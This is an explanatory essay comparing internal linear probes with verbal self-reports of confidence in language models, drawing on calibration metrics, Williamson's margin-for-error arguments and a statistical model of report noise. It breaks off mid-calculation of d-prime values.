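# Internal Probes, Verbal Self-Reports and the Margin for Error in Language Models

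## Two ways to read a model's confidence, and what a margin for error is

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers to factual questions are sometimes wrong, and the wrong answers tend to sound just like the right ones, so researchers want to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They can ask the model for an estimate or compute one from the quantities inside the model while it produces the answer, and the two estimates often disagree.

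In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York, when the correct answer is Glasgow, and put its confidence at 85 on a scale from 1 to 100. A small classifier that the researchers had trained on the model's internal numbers gave the same answer a 66.5% chance of being right. They picked this case from a group in which the two scores lay 18 to 22 points apart, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is. One wrong answer doesn't discredit either score, because even if both were accurate, about a third of answers scored at 66.5% and 15% of those scored at 85 would be wrong. Finding out which score is the better guide takes many answers.

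The 85 is a verbal report: what the model outputs about itself when someone asks. The classifier is a probe.

### How a probe works

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each hidden state holds 5,120 numbers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a hidden state in such a model can draw on all earlier tokens but no later ones. Researchers therefore usually use the hidden state at the last position of a passage.

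A linear probe turns one hidden state, h, into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ then converts this total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 0.69 gives about 0.665, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95.

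To fit the weights, Xi and colleagues ran the model on questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and had a second model grade the answers. This gave them 9,987 hidden states, each labelled 1 if the answer was correct (73.5% of them) or 0 if it was incorrect. A fitting program then searched for the w and b with the smallest total penalty, where a correct answer adds −log p and an incorrect one adds −log(1 − p). This penalises confident mistakes heavily. An output of 0.9 adds 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The program also penalised large weights, because 5,120 free weights could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training answers.

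Xi and colleagues tried every layer and seven token positions, and chose layer 24 and the last token before the final answer. By that point the model has written out its reasoning, which in the York example included the name York and the words "around 85%". The model's stated confidence could therefore have influenced the hidden state that produced the probe's lower figure.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for networks that classify images and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Fitting a probe does not change the model's weights. Asking for a verbal report differs from probing because it gives the model more text to process.

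### Two other numbers that are easy to confuse with these

Token probability, the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer, is another measure of confidence besides the probe's output and the verbal report. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) illustrates the difference with a subtraction problem, 952 − 55, to which the older model GPT-3 answers 897. A verbal report would be the text "61%" or "Medium" after the answer. The token probability is the probability the model assigned to the text "897", which a researcher can read off the output without asking the model to report its confidence. The paper also describes a hybrid method, in which the researcher appends a true-or-false question to the answer and reads off the probability of the word "True".

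Token probability attaches to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Washington", "George Washington" and "the first US president", each phrasing gets at most a third, even if the model gives no probability to any other person. The true-or-false question avoids this problem because the model evaluates an answer it has been given. Multiple choice also avoids it because each option has one letter.

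*Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts the methods into four families: token probabilities, verbal reports, agreement among repeated answers, and internal states. Other papers use "internal" differently. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated with "internal" confidence in 30 models, but its internal measure on the classification tasks is the token probability of the chosen option. A gap between the two measures on those tasks therefore doesn't show that verbal reports differ from a probe's readings.

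### What the number is about

A reading can also be accurate about one thing and useless about another. Bao and colleagues trained probes on short statements about topics such as cities, chemical elements and inventors, each labelled true or false. The output of such a probe is about a statement, whether or not anyone has asked the model a question. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), these probes work mainly when the model only has to recall a fact, and break down when it has to compute intermediate results first.

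Whether a model will answer a question correctly depends on the model as well as on the world. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) usefully distinguishes this from whether a particular answer is correct, which is a question about the world even if the model produced the answer. To measure how often the model answered a question correctly, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and took the fraction that were correct. This fraction is the success rate, so 20 correct answers out of 30 give a success rate of 67%.

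Kadavath and colleagues then trained an extra output to predict the success rate from the question alone. They retrained the whole model along with it, so it is not a probe in the strict sense. For an obscure question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, their largest model predicted 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before the question, it predicted 78%. A success rate is not quite the same as knowledge. In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model that names random whole numbers from 1 to 100 when asked for a composite one will be right about 75% of the time. Verbal reports can also be checked against success rates. *Position* (2026) describes a test that asks a model how well it expects to do on a question and scores the reply against its accuracy over repeated attempts.

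Finally, a reading may be about the model's own state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with probes for the same four states. These ratings have no answer key, so the probe serves as the standard, and a poor probe makes the comparison less reliable. Researchers who study introspection require more than a match between rating and probe. Under the criteria in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), a report must be accurate, change when the internal state changes, and come from a representation of that state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because its training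 included that description. Its experiments show that models can report their internal states accurately, but do so inconsistently.

Most studies measure whether answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work usually judges stated confidence by this standard, and Martorell and Bianchi found few studies that compare a self-report with an internal measure of the same state. So most of the evidence bears on whether the verbal report predicts correctness less well than the probe does, not on whether the report misdescribes the hidden state. A report could describe that state accurately and still be wrong about the answer, because the state itself was mistaken.

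### Boundaries and margins

Suppose a vaccine has to stay below 8 °C, and the fridge thermometer is accurate to one degree. The boundary is 8 °C, where the correct verdict changes from "keep" to "throw away". If the fridge is really at 5 °C, the display shows between 4 and 6 °C, and the verdict is right. If the fridge is at 7.5 °C, the display may show 8.3 °C, and a nurse throws away good vaccine. The thermometer is equally accurate at both temperatures, but its error can change the verdict only near the boundary.

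The margin for error is how far a case must be from the boundary for verdicts about it to be reliable. In the fridge example, the true temperature, not the displayed one, must be at least one degree from the boundary.

Suppose the nurse cannot see the display, and a colleague reads it from across the room and calls out a figure that may differ from the display by half a degree. If the fridge is at 6.7 °C, the display may show 7.7 and the colleague may call out 8.2. The called-out figure therefore needs a margin of 1.5 degrees, which is the display's margin of 1 degree plus an added margin of half a degree.

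It may not be positive. If the colleague also checks a better thermometer, the called-out figure may need less distance than the display does. If the colleague ignores the display and goes by the feel of the air, the two errors are largely unrelated, and we can't work out the size of the margin from the display. We can't assume in advance which of these colleagues a language model's verbal report resembles.

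The idea of a margin for error has a history in metrology and philosophy. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) gives guidance to inspectors who must decide from an uncertain measurement whether, for example, the mercury in a waste water sample is within its limit. It treats this decision as a problem of probability and risk. In philosophy, Dutant's *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection* discusses Timothy Williamson's example of a man who can judge a tree's height only to within an inch. Williamson argued that knowing that one knows requires a wider margin than knowing.

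For a language model, the success rate can replace the temperature, with the boundary at 50%. Kadavath and colleagues used that cut-off to separate the questions a model "knows" from the rest. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they sometimes used 25% because few questions reached 50%, so the boundary is partly a matter of choice. The measured success rate is also only an estimate of the true rate. If a question's true rate is 50%, thirty attempts will typically give a measured rate between about 32% and 68%. This sampling error is largest when the true rate is 50%.

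Unlike the thermometer, probes and verbal reports have no hard limit on their error, so "reliable" has to mean correct at some stated rate, such as in 95% of verdicts.

### Ranking and calibration

Studies seldom report margins. They report discrimination, which is how well a signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match the observed frequency of correct answers. A hypothetical set of ten answers, six of them correct, shows that a signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

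| Answer | Correct? | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 99% | 80% |
| 2 | yes | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | yes | 97% | 80% |
| 4 | yes | 96% | 80% |
| 5 | yes | 95% | 40% |
| 6 | yes | 94% | 40% |
| 7 | no | 93% | 80% |
| 8 | no | 92% | 40% |
| 9 | no | 91% | 40% |
| 10 | no | 90% | 40% |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It can be computed by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs here. Each pair earns one point if the correct answer has the higher score and half a point if the scores tie, and AUROC is the total divided by the number of pairs. A perfect signal gets 1, and chance is 0.5. Signal A gives the correct answer the higher score in all 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 1. Signal B does so in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and gives the incorrect answer the higher score in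 2, which makes 17 points out of 24, or 0.71.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. With ten equal-width bins, as Xi and colleagues use, all of Signal A's scores fall into the top bin. Their average is 94.5%, but 60% of the answers are correct, so the ECE is 0.345, which is very bad. Signal B has five answers at 80%, four of them correct, and five at 40%, two of them correct. The scores match the share of correct answers in both bins, so its ECE is zero.

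The choice of bins also affects ECE. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers into each of ten bins, and Signal A's ECE would be 0.387 by that method. ECE figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Signal A ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. Anyone who takes it at face value and trusts every answer above 50% will accept all four wrong ones, whereas a cut-off of 93.5% would separate right answers from wrong ones without error. AUROC does not reflect the poor calibration; Kadavath and colleagues call it "indifferent to calibration". A signal of 60% for every answer would have the opposite fault, with an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Some verbal reports come close to having both faults. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether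 or not they are right, which leaves almost nothing to rank their answers by.

Both measures average over all the answers in a test, so neither gives a margin for error. If most of the questions are very easy or very hard, a signal can score well even though it fails badly on the ones in between. Measuring a margin requires sorting the questions by their distance from the boundary. It also requires deciding how to set the cut-off, because a self-report that does poorly on its original scale may do well once the scale is refitted.

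The comparison tests whether the verbal report needs a larger margin than the probe to reach the same reliability, say 95% correct verdicts on whether the model's success rate on a question is above or below 50%. The margin is how far from 50% the success rate must be for a method to reach that reliability. If the probe needs 15 percentage points and the report needs 25, the added margin is 10 points.

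## Whether knowing one's own state takes a wider margin at each level

One philosophical argument seems to show, before any measurement, that a verbal report must add some margin for error, though only measurement can show how much. Timothy Williamson gave the argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), against the common idea that people have a kind of access to their own minds that they don't have to the heights of trees. He called a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, the person concerned is in a position to know that it does. Williamson argued that the only luminous conditions are what *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* calls trivial conditions, which hold in all cases or in none, so even pain and feeling cold, which look like good candidates, would not be luminous.

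### The person who slowly stops feeling cold

Johnson (2021), in *Disjunctive Luminosity*, summarises Williamson's example. A woman feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She pays attention all morning to how cold she feels, but the change is so gradual that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Now suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Williamson's reasoning then goes as follows:

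1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. If she feels cold at a given moment, she can know at that moment that she feels cold. (This is the assumption of luminosity.)
3. If she can know at a given moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. (This is the margin-for-error premise.)
4. So if she feels cold at one moment, she also feels cold a millisecond later.
5. Step 4 applies again at every millisecond from dawn onwards, so she feels cold at noon.

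But at noon she feels hot. Either step 2 or step 3 must be false, and Williamson rejects step 2. If step 3 is true, luminosity fails in the last millisecond in which she feels cold. She is not then in a position to know that she feels cold, because a millisecond later she no longer does.

Égré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, agrees with Williamson that the puzzle does not depend on the vagueness of the word "cold", even though it resembles the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. If we stipulated a sharp cut-off for feeling cold, the woman would still have only a limited ability to tell her sensations apart. The puzzle does require that the condition stop holding at some point. It does not arise if we replace "she feels cold" with "2 + 2 = 4", because that is still true at noon.

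The argument therefore depends on step 3. The case for it starts from the idea that knowledge requires reliability, so someone who would have been wrong in a very similar case doesn't know. Égré distinguishes two versions of this requirement. Safety requires that she has no false belief in similar cases. A margin for error is more demanding, because it requires that what she believes is true in all similar cases, even those where she doesn't believe it. If the woman's belief that she feels cold ended in the same millisecond as the feeling, she would never hold it falsely, so it would be safe to the end without any margin. To get from safety to step 3, Williamson must also assume that her belief, or at least her confidence, doesn't end exactly when the feeling does. Most of the objections concern this assumption.

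### One margin for each level

Williamson applies the same reasoning to knowledge. A person who knows something might be close to a case in which she doesn't know it, and then she can't know that she knows it. In the fixed-margin model, each further level of knowledge requires an additional margin of the same size.

In the model, someone knows that a quantity x is above 0 if every value closer to x than some fixed distance d is also above 0. Those values go down to just above x − d, so knowing requires x ≥ d.

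To know that she knows, she must also know the condition at each of those nearby values, so each must be at least d. Since they go down to just above x − d, we need x − d ≥ d, which gives x ≥ 2d. The next level requires every nearby value to be at least 2d, which gives x ≥ 3d. In general, n levels of knowledge require x to be at least nd.

Let x be the amount by which a model's success rate on a question exceeds 50%, and let d be 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

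| Level | Smallest x | Smallest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the rate is above 50% | 0.1 | 60% |
| Knowing that one knows | 0.2 | 70% |
| Three levels | 0.3 | 80% |
| Four levels | 0.4 | 90% |
| Five levels | 0.5 | 100% |

At a success rate of 65%, for example, every rate less than 10 points away is above 50%, so someone at 65% knows that the condition holds. But 57% is one of those rates, and someone at 57% couldn't rule out 48%. Someone at 65% therefore knows without being able to know that they know. With this margin, a sixth level of knowledge would require a success rate of 110%, which is impossible.

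Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* gives a version with whole numbers. Someone counts the people in a lecture room, gets 350, and knows that counts of this size can be off by up to 5. If the count is exactly right, she knows that there are between 345 and 355 people. The narrowest range she knows that she knows is 340 to 360, and each further level of knowledge widens the range by another 5 on both sides.

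A person who knows something without knowing that she knows it may have evidence that makes her knowing it very improbable. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) imagines someone judging the position of a single hand on an unmarked dial. She can't rule out positions up to h steps from the true one, so the most she knows is that the hand is somewhere in a range of 2h + 1 positions. She would know this only if the hand were at the midpoint of that range, and on her evidence all 2h + 1 positions are equally likely. The probability that she knows it, given her evidence, is therefore 1/(2h + 1). If h is 5, she knows the hand's position to within five steps, but the probability on her evidence that she knows this is only about 9%.

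The second level takes more distance, 2d, because it has a different boundary. The condition at the first level is a success rate above 50%, and the condition at the second is a success rate of at least 60%, the point where knowledge begins. A probe and a verbal report are usually about the same condition, so 2d does not predict how wide a language model's verbal margin will be. If both indicate whether the success rate is above 50%, the report needs more distance only if it is less accurate than the probe. The doubling applies more directly to a report such as "I'm sure that I know this", at least if we say that a model knows an answer only when its success rate is comfortably above 50%.

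The model also assumes that d is the same at every level. Williamson points out that people normally don't know the exact width of their own margin, and that there is no obvious non-arbitrary way to relate the widths at different levels. The second step could require a much narrower margin than the first, or a much wider one.

Salow shows that whether each level takes a wider margin also depends on which cases are possible. Suppose a trustworthy oracle tells the person in the lecture room that her count isn't off by 1 to 5. If there are 350 people, she can work out that there are exactly 350, and she can know that she knows it, through as many levels as she has for the oracle's reliability. She also gains all those levels for the claim that there are at most 355 people. Yet the oracle gave her no support for that claim, since it would have said the same if there had been 356. It only ruled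 out the cases in between, and her doubt at further levels had depended on those cases. Something similar would happen if a model's success rates were always below 10% or above 90%. Every possible rate within 10 points of 95% would also be above 90%, so for a model at 95%, a 10-point margin would be enough for every level.

### Whether reflection needs a margin of its own

In *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, Dokic and Égré (2009) accept that perception needs a margin for error but deny that knowledge of one's own knowledge needs another. They object to Williamson's argument about Mr Magoo, a short-sighted man who judges the height of a tree.

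Magoo can see that the tree isn't 0 inches tall. He has also thought about his poor eyesight, so he knows this rule: if he knows that the tree isn't n inches tall, then it isn't n+1 inches tall. Now suppose that whenever he knows something, he knows that he knows it, which philosophers call the KK principle. Then he knows that he knows the tree isn't 0 inches tall, and he can use the rule to conclude that it isn't 1 inch tall. Since he now knows that too, he can apply the rule again to rule out 2 inches, and eventually 66 inches, the tree's real height. Williamson concludes that the KK principle is false.

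Dokic and Égré reply that Williamson has mixed up two kinds of knowledge. Magoo sees that the tree isn't 0 inches tall, but he knows by reflection, not by sight, that he sees this. The rule about his eyesight holds only for what he knows by sight. He can apply it once, to infer that the tree isn't 1 inch tall, but he hasn't seen that this is so, so he can't apply the rule again. The absurd conclusion therefore doesn't follow, even though Magoo can know by reflection that he sees whatever he sees.

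On this view, the second level needs a margin of d, not 2d, so the added margin is zero. Égré describes a formal model with this property, based on a suggestion by Denis Bonnay. In the ordinary fixed-margin model, we test whether someone knows that she knows by checking whether she would know in each nearby case. Each check looks at the cases near that nearby case, so the distances add up. In the revised model, we return to the actual case to check whether she knows. With d = 0.1 and x = 0.15, she knows that x is above 0 and knows that she knows it.

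This proves that one can consistently accept both a margin for perception and the KK principle, but not that any actual mind works this way, because the error-free second step is an assumption of the model. The model also implies that anyone who fails to know something knows that she fails to know it. Égré finds this plausible for someone who is attending carefully to how cold she feels, but not for everyone in every situation.

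The positive case for error-free reflection rests on what the philosopher Robert Gordon calls ascent routines. Someone who wants to know whether she sees rain looks out of the window rather than inspecting her own mind, and if it is raining she says "I see that it's raining". She learns both that it is raining and that she sees it from the same look, so there is no second measurement that could go wrong.

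Égré considers a counterexample from Josh Snyder. At the eye doctor's, people discover that they can't read letters below a certain size, which seems to be perceptual knowledge of their own limits, with the same margin for error as perception. Égré answers that the visual experience supports the judgement, but the judgement itself is reflective. That seems right, but people can still misjudge their own eyesight after a visit to the eye doctor, so calling the judgement reflective doesn't settle how accurate it is.

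Égré does not claim to have shown that the added margin is always zero. He takes up Hannes Leitgeb's suggestion that two systems in the mind might be "tuned" to each other, so that one changes exactly when the other does. Both think it is partly an empirical question whether a feeling and the knowledge of it are tuned in this way. Égré adds only that knowing is more likely to be tuned to knowing that one knows than feeling cold is to knowing that one feels cold. A language model might have something like an ascent routine, in which it answers a question about its confidence from the same state that produced its original answer. We would need experiments on the network to find out whether it does.

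### States that include the belief about them

Step 3 of the cold-morning argument treats the feeling and the belief about it as separate. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that no serious defender of luminosity would grant this. According to Berker, Williamson's argument works only if a person's beliefs about a state can radically fail to match it even after ideal reflection, which defenders of luminosity deny. Suppose the feeling and the belief are constitutively linked, so that for someone who is paying attention, feeling cold partly consists in believing that one feels cold, and neither occurs without the other. The belief and the feeling then end in the same millisecond, so the woman needs no margin.

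Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, accepts for the sake of argument that knowledge requires a belief that couldn't easily have been false. But he argues that Williamson supports the premise with the wrong form of this safety rule, and that the correct form might not conflict with luminosity. This fits well with Berker's objection, because if the belief can't exist without the feeling, it couldn't easily have been false, even if the feeling is about to end.

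*Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013) defends Williamson's premise with two arguments, one for the case where there is no constitutive link between feeling cold and believing that one feels cold, and one that applies with or without the link. Without the link, the familiar argument is that the belief is likely to outlast the feeling by a moment. With the link, defenders of Williamson appeal to degrees of confidence. Even if the woman's belief ends exactly when the feeling does, her confidence fades gradually. In the last millisecond in which she feels cold, she is almost exactly as confident as in the next one, when she no longer feels cold and her confidence is misplaced. So her earlier confidence wasn't reliable enough for knowledge.

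This reply assumes, roughly, that people's dispositions to believe things are similar in very similar cases. The argument would not apply to a creature whose confidence fell from full to none at exactly the right instant. Humans probably aren't like that, and language models probably aren't either, at least on a fine scale. A very small change in a hidden state produces a small change in the probabilities of the next word, although the most probable word can still switch from "yes" to "no".

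Berker's objection is also harder to make for a success rate than for a feeling. A model's success rate doesn't include what it says about its confidence after answering. Training the model to say "90%" after every answer, and changing nothing else, would leave its success rates the same. A constitutive link is more plausible for the ratings of interest or happiness that Martorell and Bianchi collected, because one could define a model's "interest" partly by what it is disposed to say about itself. But under that definition, a probe could no longer be the independent standard for judging the ratings.

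### Theories that allow unlimited levels

If each level of knowledge requires the same extra margin, nobody can have every level of knowledge about anything that could be false in some chain of nearby cases. Goldstein's *Iterated Knowledge* argues that this result is unacceptable. Someone who has drunk two beers and doesn't know whether she is sober shouldn't drive home, even if she is sober. So the rule "drive only if you are sober" leads to the rule "drive only if you know that you are sober". The same reasoning leads to "drive only if you know that you know", and so on without end. If nobody ever has every level, nobody may ever drive. One could reply that the requirement stops after a few levels, but Goldstein discusses this reply at length and rejects it.

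Goldstein develops three weaker principles that leave room for unlimited levels without accepting KK:

- Reflective Luminosity: anyone who knows that she knows something has every further level as well. The second level can still cost extra distance, but the third and later ones are free.
- Fragility: anyone who knows something can't rule out that she has every level of knowledge about it.
- Variable Margins: there is always some margin, but its width can change from case to case.

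A made-up example shows how a margin that changes width can help. The margin d is 0.1 for values up to x = 0.2, and above that point it is half the distance to 0.2. At x = 0.3, the nearby values go down to 0.25, and repeating the step takes us to 0.225 and then 0.2125. We never reach 0.2 however often we repeat it, so someone at 0.3 knows that x is above 0, knows that she knows it, and so on at every level. Someone at 0.15 knows that x is above 0 but doesn't know that she knows it.

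Fiat (2025), in *Knowing to infinity*, argues that we don't have to weaken the margin principle, because it is consistent with someone knowing some things at every level and others at only a few. *Inexact knowledge and dynamic introspection* rejects how Williamson sets up the problem. It separates the situation before someone looks, the act of looking, and what she knows afterwards, and argues that the case against KK is no longer convincing once we treat observation as a change in knowledge.

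Both sides accept the first margin, since neither thinks Magoo can tell a 66-inch tree from a 67-inch one by eye. They disagree about whether the next level of knowledge requires a wider margin, and neither has an argument that establishes how much wider, if at all, it would be for a system nobody has measured.

### Whose margin a probe's margin is

In all these examples, each person is trying to know their own state, whereas with a probe someone else learns about the state. A doctor with a good X-ray can locate a fracture to the millimetre while the patient knows only that the leg hurts. A sharper X-ray would improve only the doctor's knowledge. Similarly, the model that Xi and colleagues studied had neither the grades behind their probe nor the probe's output, so the margin of such a probe describes what the researchers can tell about the model.

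Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three ways a system can have information. A system *contains* information if someone who examined its internal states could in principle recover it. It *uses* information that affects which conclusions it reaches and which of them it keeps when someone challenges them. Information is *available* to its self-assessment if it affects the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified. Agolli argues that language models can contain information about their own errors, and in some cases use it, without having it available when they assess themselves.

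If a probe can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, the model contains information about its errors. The model uses that information if it causes the model to abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones when a user objects. The information is available to the model's self-assessment if it causes the model to state lower confidence in wrong answers. A model could meet the first two conditions and still report a confidence of 85 after every answer.

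The probe, the model's willingness to give up an answer when challenged, and its stated confidence each have their own margin. For example, the probe might be reliable on questions whose success rate is at least 5 points from 50%, the model's behaviour under challenge from 15 points, and its stated confidence only from 30. The margin for stated confidence would then be 25 points wider than the probe's, but that difference alone wouldn't show that the model fails to use what the probe detects, since its behaviour under challenge would be reliable much closer to 50%. The probe's reliability at 5 points wouldn't amount to self-knowledge either, because the model couldn't give a user a reliable report at that distance.

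On Agolli's definition, a system also contains more than any particular probe finds. Another method might recover more from the same hidden states than a linear probe does, so the linear probe can need a wider margin than the best possible observer would. The model's later layers might also extract information that the linear probe misses, in which case the verbal report could need a smaller margin than the probe.

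## How noise and bias in the report would widen the margin

Once we put numbers on the errors, we can use a statistical model to calculate how much wider a report's margin would be, which the arguments over luminosity leave open. The model has two stages, like the fridge thermometer and the colleague who calls out its display.

Let s be a question's true distance from the boundary, positive above it and negative below. The internal evidence x, which is what a probe picks up, equals s plus an error. The report r starts from x and adds a constant bias b and an error of its own:

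x = s + e₁

r = x + b + e₂

Suppose the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. A reading above 0 counts as the verdict "above the boundary".

### Two errors that partly cancel

The two errors, e₁ and e₂, have standard deviations u and v. Without bias, the report's total error is e₁ + e₂. The variances of independent errors add, so the total has a standard deviation of √(u² + v²). This is less than u + v because the second error often has the opposite sign from the first and cancels part of it.

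If u = 1 and v = 0.75, the total spread is √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25. A normal error falls more than 1.645 spreads below zero only 5% of the time, so the probe gives the right verdict 95% of the time at a distance of 1.645. The report reaches the same accuracy at a distance of 1.25 × 1.645 = 2.056, so its margin is wider by 0.41. If one unit is 10 percentage points of success rate, the probe is reliable from about 66% upwards and the report from about 71%.

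| Spread of the report's own error | Total spread | Margin for 95% | Added margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.645 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.84 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.33 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.68 | 2.03 |

The second error barely widens the margin when it is small compared with the first, but accounts for most of the margin when it is much larger. The percentage by which the margin widens doesn't depend on the level of reliability we ask for. With v = 0.75, the margin is 25% wider at 99% reliability too.

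If the errors have hard limits, the margin is the sum of those limits. If e₁ never exceeds 1 and e₂ never exceeds 0.75, guaranteeing the verdict requires a distance of 1.75, because both errors could reach their limits in the same direction. This is why the margins in the fridge example added up. Adding a second error of equal size doubles the margin when both have hard limits, but widens it by only 41% when both are normal.

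The report's margin depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If they have correlation c, the total spread is √(u² + v² + 2cuv). With the same u and v, a correlation of 0.6 gives the report a margin of 2.58, while a correlation of −0.6 gives it a margin of 1.34, which is smaller than the probe's. A negative correlation means that errors added in the report tend to offset errors in the internal evidence, as when the colleague also checks a better thermometer.

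### Bias, squeezed scales and rounding

Now let b = 0.5, so that the report is overconfident by half a unit. This bias pushes towards the right verdict above the boundary, where the margin shrinks from 2.056 to 1.556, and towards the wrong one below it, where the margin grows to 2.556. Above the boundary, the report therefore has a smaller margin than the probe, even though it is noisier. In the extreme case, a model that reports "95%" after every answer gives the right verdict for every question above the boundary, at any distance, and the wrong verdict for every question below it.

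Bias is easier to correct than noise. If we know b, we can move the cut-off from 0 to 0.5, and both margins return to 2.056. But one cut-off can't correct a bias that varies. If a model overstates by one unit on history questions and not at all on science, a cut-off of 0.5 leaves each topic half a unit off, in opposite directions.

A report can also respond too weakly to the evidence. Suppose it halves x before its own error is added. The same error of 0.75 then corresponds to 1.5 units of evidence, so the total spread is 1.80 and the margin is 2.97. Rescaling the report afterward doesn't undo this, because it also rescales the error.

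Confidence scales cause this kind of squeezing near their ends. If a model converts evidence to a percentage with the sigmoid function, one extra unit of evidence moves the report by up to 25 points near 50%, but by less than 5 points near 95%. A 5-point error in the report therefore corresponds to 0.2 units of evidence at 50% and about 1 unit at 95%. The same reporting error can widen the margin more for an overconfident model if its reports on borderline questions are already near the top of the scale. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher.

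Rounding is usually less harmful. Suppose a model rounds to the nearest ten, and a user counts 50 or more as "above". The user then accepts every unrounded value from 45 up, which lowers the cut-off by 5 points. For a single yes-or-no verdict, rounding therefore works like a bias, not like noise. If the user instead treats a report of 50 as no verdict, the margin grows by 5 points on both sides. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini that used only 12 distinct values ranked its answers about as well as one that used 81, according to *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025).

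### What the first error is in a language model

In people, e₁ is partly random, since the same faint image makes a different impression each time. A language model computes identical values from identical input. As Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, its variation comes from differences between inputs that are equally hard. A reliability of 95% therefore means the verdict is right on 95% of the questions at a given distance. Repeating a question word for word doesn't reveal whether it is among the other 5%. But if e₂ comes from random sampling of the report's words, averaging several reports reduces it. Averaging nine reports with independent errors of 0.75 would reduce the margin from 2.06 to 1.70.

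Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the first equation describes real models. They asked models that accept images to make simple two-way choices, such as which of two patches has more contrast, and varied the strength of the evidence. They also asked two of the models which of two cities has more people. As a candidate for x, they used the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities.

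The equation predicts that stronger evidence goes with more confidence in right answers and less in wrong ones. With a spread of 1, the average size of x rises from 1.01 at s = 0.5 to 2.06 at s = 2 when the choice is right, but falls from 0.64 to 0.37 when it is wrong. A wrong choice at s = 2 requires e₁ to fall below −2, and it usually falls only slightly below, which leaves x close to zero.

Kumaran and colleagues found this pattern in all but one combination of model and simple task; in the exception, confidence in wrong answers stayed flat. The pattern also appeared in the city comparisons, although the models did poorly on them (one model chose the right city 61.8% of the time). It did not appear when models counted or looked for objects in blurred images. The logit difference still predicted correctness there, but nobody knows how blur translates into evidence for one answer, so the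 model of the first stage makes no clear prediction.

These results support x = s + e₁ for simple choices, but they concern token probability and provide little evidence about the second equation. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that verbal confidence may involve a further stage of evaluation. If so, the model may do more at that stage than add noise.

### Inferring the added noise from published scores

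Published studies seldom report u and v, but they do report AUROC, and we can estimate u and v from it under some assumptions. Suppose that a signal's scores are normally distributed among both the correct and the incorrect answers, with the same standard deviation in each group. The distance between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), a term from signal detection theory.

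Pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random. The difference between their scores averages d′ spreads, and it varies with a spread √2 times as large as that of a single score. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose that on the same answers a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and a verbal report one of 0.74. This gap lies within the range of 0.09 to 0.15 that *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives for recall and logical reasoning. The calculation then runs as follows:

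1. An AUROC of 0.85 gives d′ = 1.47 for the probe.
2. An AUROC of 0.74 gives d′ = 0.91 for the report.
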